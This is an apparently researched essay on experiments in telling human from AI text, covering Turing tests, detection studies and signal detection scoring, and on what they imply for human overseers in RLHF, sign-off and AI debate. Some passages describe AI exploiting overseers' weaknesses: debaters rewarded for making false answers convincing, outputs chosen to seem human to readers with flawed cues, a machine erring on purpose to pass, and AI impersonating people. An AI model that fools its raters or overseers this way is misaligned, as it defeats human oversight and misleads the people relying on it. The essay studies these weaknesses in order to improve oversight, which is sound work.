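# What Experiments on Telling Humans from AI Reveal About the Reliability of Human Overseers

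## What the experiments test and what oversight asks of people

In a discrimination experiment, people judge whether a human or an AI produced something, such as a poem, a news story, an argument or one side of a live conversation, and the experimenter knows the answer. Researchers first proposed such studies to find out how well machines could imitate people. The results also show how well people can tell the two apart, which matters because much of the effort to keep AI systems safe relies on people who read what an AI has written and decide whether to accept it.

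*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) prints a few of its trials. In one, a participant had five minutes to chat in two windows on a split screen, writing first in both. One window led to another participant and the other to a language model, a system that produces text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The participant was then asked which of the two witnesses was human, how confident they were, and why. They chose Witness A with 87% confidence and explained, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Witness B was the human, and Witness A was GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI. It had been given a persona prompt, which is an instruction to act as a particular human character, in this case a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

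In these experiments, the judge is the person who tries to tell humans from AI. An overseer is someone whose ratings, verdicts or approvals are used to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. Both may be people at a screen deciding what to believe, but whether a finding about one applies to the other depends on what each has to decide.

### From the imitation game to language models

The design goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with what he called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, so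 the game measures how often people judge wrongly. He also sketched the modern form of the experiment, with several interrogators and statistics on how often they identified the players correctly. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

From the beginning, Turing's design called for an average interrogator rather than an expert. To explain this choice, Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points to Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour feels little temptation to credit it with intelligence, so experts would lean towards answering "machine" because of their own training.

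In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA that could hold a typed conversation. The program's method is simple, as *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains. It looks for a keyword, splits the sentence around it and puts some of the pieces back together with a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works without any information about what hating is. Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking.

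*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines, though people remember it as the first chatbot. This is a hypothesis about his intentions, but his 1966 paper does sketch such research. Researchers could let people believe that a human was typing in another room, then gradually make the program worse to see when they stopped believing it. Or they could tell people from the start that they were talking to a machine and find out what they came to believe about it. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments himself.

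Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked one day to try it. She typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion. The story is weak evidence because it concerns one person and comes from the man who wrote the program, but it does separate knowing what a program is from how one behaves toward it. The secretary presumably knew she was typing to a machine and still wanted privacy from her employer.

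Researchers came to call people's readiness to see a mind in a computer's behaviour the ELIZA effect. Gonçalves complains that Weizenbaum had replaced Turing's question, whether a machine could learn to imitate human intelligence, with the question of how easily computers mislead people. From the early 1990s into the 2010s, the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest held in Turing's name, still attracted programs in Weizenbaum's style, and one called PC Therapist won the first three rounds. Weizenbaum's question is more useful for deciding how far to trust a human overseer, though the change may well have been a mistake for anyone who cares mainly about machine intelligence.

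Whether people can tell humans from AI has become a pressing question because some language models now pass Turing's three-person test. Jones and Bergen leave open whether passing measures intelligence. They value the test as a measure of two narrower abilities: standing in for a person without the other party noticing, and getting people to hold a false belief.

### Three kinds of oversight that depend on people

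In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at a model's outputs, often two answers to the same request, and say which is better. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Raters therefore compare quality, which involves both facts and values. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" as the sort of statements that a rater should prefer. One wrong rating does little damage, and scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but when most raters share a mistake, training teaches the model to repeat it. Irving and Askell warn that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people say are best. It could produce plausible but wrong answers without intending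 to deceive.

A second kind of oversight is sign-off, where a person approves or rejects a piece of AI work, such as a legal summary or a change to a computer program, before anyone acts on it. The overseer has to decide whether the item is good enough to use, and may have no second item to compare it with. Rejecting sound work wastes time, and approving faulty work lets through errors that may be hard to undo. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), on public defenders' views of AI, describes a case where both mistakes are serious. Public defenders are lawyers who represent people who can't afford one, and the video evidence they must review has grown from a single dashboard recording to as many as twelve streams of footage. An AI could sift this footage, but if it misses the decisive moment, the lawyer may lose an opportunity critical to the case, and the AI's output may show no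 sign of the omission. To find it, the lawyer would have to watch hours of footage, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

Debate, a more ambitious proposal, is a form of scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which is correct. In an example from Irving and Askell, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this exchange, not think of the passport problem. The method is attractive because a person may be able to check an argument that they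 could never have come up with. But since the debaters train only to win, a wrong verdict also rewards whatever made the false answer convincing. To test whether a second debater helps, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

### Origin judgements and correctness judgements

The participant who chose Witness A gave an origin judgement, a verdict on who or what produced something. The overseers just described mostly have to give correctness judgements, verdicts on whether an answer, argument or piece of work is right. Ratings also cover matters of taste and value, where "right" has a looser meaning. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about origin judgements as evidence about correctness judgements.

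An exchange in Turing's paper shows how different judging an answer's correctness can be from judging its source. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, a witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. If the witness is such a machine, an interrogator who notices the mistake may conclude that the witness is human, and so misjudge the source because they judged the answer correctly. Another interrogator might accept the sum but still suspect a machine because the pause seemed odd. Humans and machines both give right and wrong answers, so knowing which of them gave an answer doesn't establish whether it is correct.

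Besides, an overseer usually knows the source already, so even perfect skill at spotting AI text would add nothing to what they know. The rater knows that a model wrote both answers, and the lawyer knows that software went through the footage. One exception, which Jones and Bergen mention, is social engineering, where an AI poses as a person to manipulate somebody. Anyone guarding against that needs to identify the source correctly.

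Origin experiments are relevant to oversight partly because the two tasks are so similar. Carro and colleagues had their debate judges choose one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, much like the verdict on Witness A. In both tasks, judges cannot observe the answer directly and have to infer it from signs. A judge of origin uses typos, slang, evasions, or "vibes", while an overseer who cannot work out the answer alone has to rely on the text's fluency, detail, and apparent confidence. Researchers can find out which signs people use, and whether those signs are reliable, by collecting judges' reasons and comparing them with the truth.

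Stated confidence also matters, because overseers do not need to be right every time if they can tell when a judgment is beyond their ability. They can then ask for help or refuse to approve. This requires calibration, meaning that judges' stated confidence matches how often they are right. One wrong verdict given with 87% confidence proves nothing about calibration, since some verdicts at that level should be wrong, but many trials would reveal any mismatch.

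The experiments also bear on how presentation affects judges. Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 with and without the persona prompt, which changed the model's manner while the underlying model stayed the same. If verdicts shift under a change like that, manner sways judges, and it is reasonable to ask whether a polished wrong answer would also sway an overseer.

Skill at telling human text from AI text doesn't automatically carry over to judging whether the text is correct. A typo is fair evidence of a human author but, if anything, slight evidence against the quality of the work. A judge could be good at one task and bad at the other, so a score on one is no estimate of the other. Judgments of origin are easy to score because the experimenters know where each text came from. Scoring judgments of correctness requires someone who knows the right answer, and people most want help with overseeing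 AI on questions where nobody does.

### The case for testing the people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, made the argument that connects these experiments to AI safety. They start from the aim of building AI that reliably does what people want. Nobody can write down what people want as precise rules, so developers have to learn it by asking. If people answered every question reliably, the only remaining doubts would concern the machine learning. But people have biases and limited knowledge, they can think about a question for only so long, and their answers change with its wording. How well the method works therefore depends on facts about human psychology, and somebody has to run experiments on people to learn those facts because work on the algorithms won't reveal them.

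Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people for millions of short interactions, in which case a few gifted experts would not be enough. They suspected that debate has a threshold of judge ability, above which the method would correct judges' errors and below which it would amplify them. They did not know which side of it people fall on. They also noted that few people had studied what makes a good judge, quoting the writer Brian Christian's observation that practical writing about the Turing test is nearly all about making good bots and hardly ever about being a good judge.

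One of their own informal trials shows the kind of failure they had in mind. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert could easily have cleared up but never noticed. In the next debate, the judge was allowed to ask questions throughout. This trial among colleagues doesn't measure how often judges fail, but the problem was in the communication between two people, and tests of the software alone would have missed it.

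AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. They said a fair test requires that the experimenters know the true answer and the judge does not, that the false answer is plausible, and that the debaters know more than the judge. They thought developers could improve human judgment by training judges, selecting the better ones or having them work in teams. Developers can also decline to use AI on questions that people turn out to judge badly.

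They worried most about false reassurance, where an experiment makes a method seem to work when it does not. Human debaters may be poor liars, through lack of practice or inclination, and then honesty wins for reasons that would not hold against a capable AI. Using AI debaters instead does not quite remove this problem. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for both debaters. They feared that the two sides would drift towards the same position because developers tune such models to be truthful, so they had to instruct each debater to keep its arguments consistent with its assigned side.

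## Setting up the test and scoring the judge

The way experimenters set up a test or count its results can also give false reassurance. The same people judging the same model can get different scores depending on whether they see texts one at a time or in pairs, and whether they are warned to look out for AI. Before using a figure like "55% correct" to decide how far to trust an overseer, it helps to know how the test was set up and what the figure counts.

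### Single items and pairs

In the simplest design, a judge sees one item at a time and decides whether a human or an AI produced it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) uses this design. Each participant judged both human and AI articles, all English nonfiction under 1,000 words. The task is realistic, since a teacher or editor usually has one text and nothing to compare it with. But judges can favour one verdict, for example by flagging every article because they suspect AI everywhere, and the experimenters then have to separate that habit from skill.

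In the paired design, the judge sees one human text and one AI text and says which is which. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native speakers of Czech compared human writing with texts from OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way. A general suspicion of AI can't affect the answer, because exactly one text in each pair comes from a machine. Judges may still favour whichever text comes first, so experimenters randomise the order. Pairs also make the task easier, since the judge only has to decide which text seems more machine-like, not whether a single text seems machine-like enough to flag. A person signing off on one piece of AI work has no second text to compare it with.

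Some experiments combine features of both designs. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a reader judged 120 introductions to research papers one at a time. The set included the original introduction and an AI version for each paper, so the reader could not use the topic to tell which was which. The researchers placed the two versions at least 20 places apart to keep the reader from noticing the pairing and comparing them.

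### Conversations with one witness or two

Live experiments involve a similar choice between one witness and two. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, like Turing's original game, the judge talks to a human and an AI. The usual score here is the AI's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human.

Jones and Bergen (2024) chose the two-party version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. It is easier to run, and the verdict on the AI doesn't depend on how human another participant seems. In a three-party game, an AI can win because the real person gave curt or odd answers.

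Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, prefer the three-party version of the test, which they consider more demanding. It is also the only version for which Turing specified a standard of comparison. They read that standard as the judges' error rate in Turing's man-and-woman game, rather than 50%, so they ran that game too, with 37 trials of each kind. Its error rate shows how often judges fail against a human pretender, which a comparison with chance cannot show.

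They also dropped the time limit. In a five-minute game with two witnesses, the judge has to divide the time between them, and a chatbot that gives long answers can leave time for fewer questions. An untimed game is probably a better measure of what judges can do, though a timed one may be closer to what people do when they have a queue of items waiting.

### What judges know beforehand

Experimenters also have to decide whether to mention AI at all. In one experiment in *A truly human interface*, the researchers wanted participants in an everyday frame of mind, so they told them only that the study was about how strangers talk when they first meet. Participants then had a ten-minute conversation without knowing that a chatbot was choosing their partner's words. This design tests whether people notice an AI when they have no reason to look for one. Warning them beforehand would instead test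 how well they can detect one.

People may be much better at identifying an AI when they are warned that they might be talking to one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 detection studies, includes an experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026) in which participants had text conversations with an AI and with a human experimenter. Participants who were warned beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned. But only 21 people took part, all of them women. Even if each figure were based on all 21 participants, the 95% intervals would run from about 65% to 95% and from about 32% to 71%, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

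The 52% is also ambiguous. A person who never thinks of chatbots will take every partner for a human. If half the partners are AIs, that person scores 50%, even if they would be good at spotting AI once warned. The warning may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling AI from humans. Similarly, an overseer who knows that an AI did the work could miss a fault they are able to spot because they aren't expecting that kind of fault.

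The share of AI items in a test also matters, because judges who know it should take it into account, and the effect can be strong. Experimenters often set the share at half so that someone who guesses will be right half the time. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests language models as judges, told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text is AI from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal judge would therefore multiply the odds for every text by 16 (a shift of 2.77 on the natural-log scale), and would switch from "probably human" to "probably AI" on many texts even though the texts were the same. If experimenters keep the share secret, judges will guess it.

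Many experiments include a weak system that attentive judges should catch, such as ELIZA in Turing tests. If judges miss it, they may not have been trying, or the experiment may be too small to detect a large difference. But an experiment that detects a terrible imitator may still be too small to detect a slight weakness in a good one.

### Texts with two authors

Experimenters need to know the truth to score a verdict, and the truth is harder to define when a person and an AI have both worked on a text. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot. About half saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of pieces, each pairing a warned writer with an unwarned one, and picked the piece "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13%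 of the time.

The 54% figure measures perceived humanness, or which piece seemed more human to the judges, rather than accuracy. The judges were not told that both writers had access to AI, and most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word, so most pairs had no right answer.

One warned writer never messaged the chatbot. Judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time, and those picks are the closest the experiment has to correct answers. Without this writer, the overall figure drops to 52.1%. Tabach regards the effect as weaker but still present. By the same statistical test, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 7 times in 100, so the evidence that a warning makes people's writing seem more human is weak.

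Experimenters could avoid the problem by using only texts with a single author, but that would leave out much of what people now write. They could instead ask judges a question that has an answer, such as how much of a text came from the chatbot, and check their answers against saved chat logs.

### Separating skill from a leaning towards one verdict

Once the truth is known, each verdict on a single item has one of four outcomes. If the item is AI, the judge either flags it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If the item is human, the judge either flags it (a false alarm) or correctly lets it pass. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human items flagged. The same terms apply to an overseer looking for faulty outputs among sound ones.

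Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study the senses, turns these two rates into one measure of the judge's skill and another of the judge's leaning toward one answer. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, explains the idea. Each item gives the judge some evidence, which here means how machine-like it seems. AI items seem more machine-like on average than human ones, but on a graph the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a cut-off and flags everything above it as AI.

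Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, says where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between the peaks. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

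Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds of item apart. The judge leans towards flagging items when c is negative and towards letting them pass when c is positive.

Suppose judge A flags 90% of AI texts but also 80% of human texts, while judge B flags 55% of AI texts and 45% of human texts. If half the texts are AI, A is right on 90% of the AI texts and 20% of the human texts, which averages 55%. B is right on 55% of each, so the two judges have the same accuracy. For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.80) is 0.84, which gives a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. For B, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.45) is −0.13, which gives a d′ of 0.25.

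| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 45% |
| Accuracy when half the texts are AI | 55% | 55% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.06 | 0 |

So A is somewhat better than B at telling the texts apart but loses the advantage by flagging nearly everything. With a neutral cut-off, A would be right about 59% of the time. B has no bias to correct, so B could improve only by learning to tell the texts apart better. These calculations assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which is never exactly true.

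This distinction matters when someone claims that training has made people better judges. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), trainers showed participants 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, which could have simply taught them to say "AI" more often. But d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved only 0.12 towards "AI", a shift small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a real gain in skill, although the experiment doesn't rule out a modest change in leaning.

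Hit and false-alarm rates of 0% or 100% need an adjustment, because z is infinite at those values. Such rates are most likely when a judge is very good or gives few verdicts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), on whether people recognise AI teammates, adds half a hit to the total and one to the number of AI items, and adjusts false alarms the same way. A judge who catches ten AIs out of ten then has a hit rate of 95%. Participants could also answer "not sure", and the researchers left those answers out of d′. This is reasonable, but it means the score covers only the cases where people were willing to commit to an answer.

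Pairs have their own formula:

d′ = √2 · z(share correct)

The √2 appears because the judge is comparing two uncertain impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either one. A judge with a d′ of 1 gets about 76% of pairs right but at best 69% of single items. Scoring 55% on pairs means a d′ of 0.18, compared with judge B's 0.25 for the same percentage on single texts. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) use d′ for paired answers, along with a criterion that measures any preference for the first or second answer.

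### When AI texts are rare

Outside experiments, the kind of item a judge is looking for rarely makes up half the total. Suppose the base rate is 5%, so 2,000 texts include 100 from AI and 1,900 from humans. Judge A flags 90 of the AI texts and 1,520 of the human ones, so only 5.6% of A's 1,610 flags are correct. Judge B flags 55 AI texts and 855 human ones, so 6.0% of B's 910 flags are correct. If the judges had picked texts at random, about 5% of their flags would have been correct.

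Both judges' hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and c are the same as before, because none of these depends on the mix of human and AI texts. Accuracy does depend on it, and A's falls from 55% to 23.5%, while B's stays the same. Yet someone who passed every text as human without reading it would now be 95% accurate and catch no AI texts.

A's verdicts still have some value, because only 10 of the 390 texts A passes are AI (2.6%), compared with 4.1% of those B passes. When a judge flags almost everything, a pass is somewhat informative even though a flag tells us little. For most flags to be correct at this base rate, a judge who catches 90% of AI texts would need a false-alarm rate below about 4.7%. The same arithmetic applies when overseers sign off on AI work that is usually sound. Most objections from an overseer with a moderate false-alarm rate will be to sound work.

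### Errors in reading the results

Verdicts from one judge provide less information than the same number from different judges. If a judge believes that slang always means a human, ten of their verdicts may mostly repeat that opinion. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's results. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, collected 2,500 verdicts by having 50 people read 50 conversations each. If ρ were only 0.05, these would provide as much information as about 725 independent verdicts, and the margin of error would grow from 2 percentage points to 3.6.

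Repeated items cause the same problem. Tabach's test treated all 1,999 verdicts as independent, although each judge gave about eight and each of the 41 pieces appeared in roughly a hundred pairs. The test gave a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments, but Tabach acknowledges that this value may be too small. More verdicts on the same 21 writers wouldn't show much about how a warning affects other writers.

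The study of research introductions is an extreme case because it had only one reader. That reader got 108 of 120 right, with six mistakes of each kind, for a d′ of about 2.6. This is strong evidence about that reader but almost none about other readers. Turing planned to use several interrogators, which guards against this problem, and *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) treats this as fundamental to the test. A study may have the problem if it reports many verdicts but few judges, or doesn't report the number of judges. Jones and Bergen avoided it in their 2024 experiment by having each participant play one game.

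Ramos calculated the uncertainty around each study's accuracy using the number of judges as the sample size, ignoring how many verdicts each judge gave. This can make the intervals too wide, so that more studies look compatible with guessing.

Another common mistake is to read "not significantly different from chance" as proof that judges were guessing, when the experiment may only have been too small. Experimenters need about 780 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%. Ramos found accuracies as high as 67% among studies that expressed doubt that people could beat chance. The 67% came from a study of running plans with six judges. Another study concluded that 45 mental health clinicians could not distinguish AI advice from experts' advice, based on a p-value of 0.27. Supporting that conclusion requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude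 any level of skill that would matter.

Leaving out the false-alarm rate can be just as misleading. Ramos cites an experiment by Alkhofi (2025) in which 20 language instructors identified machine translations only 28% of the time, against a supposed chance rate of 50%. But if the instructors judged translations one at a time, guessing would produce a 50% hit rate only for those who said "machine" half the time. Those who said it less often would have a lower hit rate whether or not they had any skill, so we can't judge their skill without knowing how often they flagged human translations.

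Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment shows how much judges' verdicts on real humans can change the conclusion. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of its games, with an interval from 44% to 63%, and the paper's title states that people cannot distinguish it from a human. However, judges took real humans for humans significantly more often, in 67% of games. They therefore correctly identified GPT-4 as AI 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook humans for AI 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.34. As a group, the judges could tell GPT-4 from a person, though poorly, and their bias towards answering "human" hid some of that ability.

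## Testing judges on written text

Readers judging from text alone usually do slightly better than chance, and sometimes worse. On an even mix of human and AI texts, a judge who scores 50% is getting no usable information from the texts, while one who reliably scores 30% has noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read five passages of a single type (stories, local news or recipes), each a little over 100 words long. People wrote some of the passages, and the rest came from one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) or the much larger GPT-3 (2020).

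Readers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 groups, readers judged about two-thirds of the texts to be human, perhaps because they were reluctant to suspect a machine. They flagged about 36% of the GPT-3 texts and about 35% of the human ones as machine-written, so d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart separately from any such bias, was roughly zero.

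The researchers then sorted the reasons readers gave in 150 of the GPT-3 responses. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text meant. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some attributing spelling mistakes to humans and others to machines. One wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer." Another reader attributed a GPT-3 story to a human, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

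Clark and colleagues gave another 1,170 people one of three short trainings before the same task. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after three practice pairs, and 55% after three single practice texts with explained answers. Only the last was a statistically significant improvement, and it wasn't significant within any one kind of text. It looks like a gain in skill rather than just more suspicion, since the hit rate rose by about 14 points and the false-alarm rate by only about 4. However, accuracy rose by only five points, while the share of verdicts that readers marked "definitely" rose from about half to nearly two-thirds.

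### The cues that readers rely on

In a larger set of experiments, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) found that readers were barely better than chance at identifying AI texts, yet agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random. They must have shared some ideas about how AI writes, but those ideas weren't helping them identify it.

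The 4,600 participants in the six experiments read short profiles like those on Airbnb, dating sites or freelancing sites. In the three main experiments, real users had written half the profiles, and versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 fine-tuned on such profiles had generated the other half. Participants' accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Neither bonuses for good scores nor feedback after each verdict made a difference, although *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* reports that training with explicit feedback can work.

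To find out what the shared ideas were, the researchers first asked participants to explain one of their verdicts. People don't always know why they decided something, so the researchers used these explanations only to choose features to measure, such as how often a profile used "I" or mentioned family. Software counted most of the features, but it could not reliably identify nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical profiles, so a separate group of 1,300 people marked those.

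They then fitted two statistical models to the same features. One predicted whether readers would suspect AI, and the other predicted whether AI had in fact written the profile. Comparing the two shows which cues were any good:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | Human | Human |
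| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human |
| Long words | AI | Human |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| Contractions | Human | AI |
| First-person pronouns | Human | Neither |
| Family topics | Human | Neither |
| Focus on past events | Human | Neither |

Readers also gave the useful cues too little weight. Repetition in a profile raised the odds that AI had written it by 47%, but raised the odds that readers suspected AI by only 8%. Noticing repetition and nonsense helped readers, but they canceled out that gain by treating grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI. Mentions of family and the past also influenced their judgments without helping them identify AI text.

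A simple rule flagged a profile if anyone in the separate group had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because it used answers from two or three people per profile, while each direct judgment came from one person. Still, the result shows that people could notice useful evidence when asked about it.

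Readers are also predictable because they rely on the same bad cues. The researchers trained programs to predict whether readers would take a profile for human. The programs were right about 58% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 54% they would have achieved by always predicting "human." But the researchers didn't need good predictions for every profile, because they could generate a large number and keep those rated most likely to seem human. They kept the top-scoring fifth and drew 100 profiles from it for each of three further experiments.

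One of the selected profiles, supposedly by a freelancer looking for work, begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." It mentions living in Iowa and making people laugh, but no trade. The researchers had changed only which of the language model's outputs people saw, not the model itself. Readers judged the selected profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% for profiles by real people. In a test with equal numbers of selected and real profiles, readers would be right 43% of the time at these rates.

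Nonsense and repetition were weaknesses of models from 2019 and 2020, so the list of good cues is probably out of date. But the method of exploiting bad cues doesn't depend on which cues they are, because it needs only a record of people's verdicts and a supply of text to choose from. RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings, provides both.

### No signal or the wrong rule

In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a judge who always answers "human" scores 50%. To do reliably worse, a judge has to label human texts as AI more often than actual AI texts, which makes d′ negative.

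In a poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, published in 2024, 1,634 people each judged whether ten poems were written by a human or by AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Five were by a famous poet, such as Walt Whitman or Sylvia Plath, and five were imitations of that poet by ChatGPT-3.5. Participants were right 46.6% of the time (cited in Dibia, 2026, *Is This Book AI-Generated?*), slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing. Even if each person's ten verdicts counted as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 49%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be luck.

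The poems were not hard to tell apart. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) proposes a rule that ignores meaning and attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly, and five of its six mistakes on human poems are Shakespeare's own sonnets. Davis had seen the poems before writing the rule, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The rule also correctly classified 85% of the 702 human poems in an anthology, but he didn't test it on new poems by ChatGPT.

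When explaining their verdicts, participants said that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's. They seem to have expected a machine to write confusing verse, but in this set people wrote the confusing poems and ChatGPT wrote plain, regular rhymes. Of the participants, 90% read poetry a few times a year at most. Those who reported more experience with poetry did no better, although the sample had so few regular readers that a difference would have been hard to detect.

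The lowest score in Ramos's review, 28% for language instructors judging machine translations, has a similar explanation. In *Man vs. machine*, Alkhofi (2025) had professors rate English-to-Arabic translations by 20 Saudi students and by Google Translate. The professors rated Google's translations higher overall, but often credited the better translations to students and the poorer ones to the machine. A general reluctance to answer "machine" could also produce a low hit rate, but it wouldn't explain why their mistakes depended on quality. The professors could judge quality but wrongly expected the machine's translations to be worse. That expectation was probably reasonable when translation software was less capable.

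A low score doesn't always mean that raters are following a wrong rule, because the score expected from guessing depends on how many answers they can choose from. Human raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* were right only 19% of the time, but they could also call a text a mixture of human and AI writing, so guessing would not have produced 50%. On the texts that were purely human or purely AI, 8 of their 31 definite verdicts were right. Independent guesses would do that badly only about 5 times in 1,000. It therefore seems likely that the raters followed a wrong rule, but 31 verdicts are not many, and verdicts from the same rater aren't independent.

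Scores at chance and scores below chance call for different remedies. If reviewers score 50%, their verdicts are useless as they stand, and anyone relying on them needs other evidence or other reviewers. If they reliably score 30%, it's worth finding out what rule they use, because they may only need to learn that it's backwards. Reversing all their verdicts would give 70%, but that would stop working as soon as the reviewers or the AI changed. It also helps to score each reviewer separately, because a group average of 50% could mean that everyone is guessing, or that half score 70% and half score 30%.

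### Why recent results run from 28% to 100%

Ramos collected 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 17 expressed doubt that people could beat chance, six concluded that they could, and the rest took no clear position. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from small groups. The 28% comes from the professors in Alkhofi's study, who numbered 20 according to Ramos and 22 according to Alkhofi. The 100% comes from two expert poets who both spotted the AI poem. Under Ramos's method for calculating confidence intervals, two correct judges out of two are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 34% to 100%.

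Accuracy varies much less among the text studies with more than 100 readers, from roughly chance to 66%. Readers of restaurant reviews were right 53% of the time. Medical students and doctors could not tell AI exam questions from human ones, perhaps because a multiple-choice question leaves little room for style. The 66% came from 576 Hungarian speakers reading stories in Hungarian. AI may write Hungarian less naturally than English, or AI stories may be easier to identify than AI reviews, but we can't separate the effects of language and genre with only one study.

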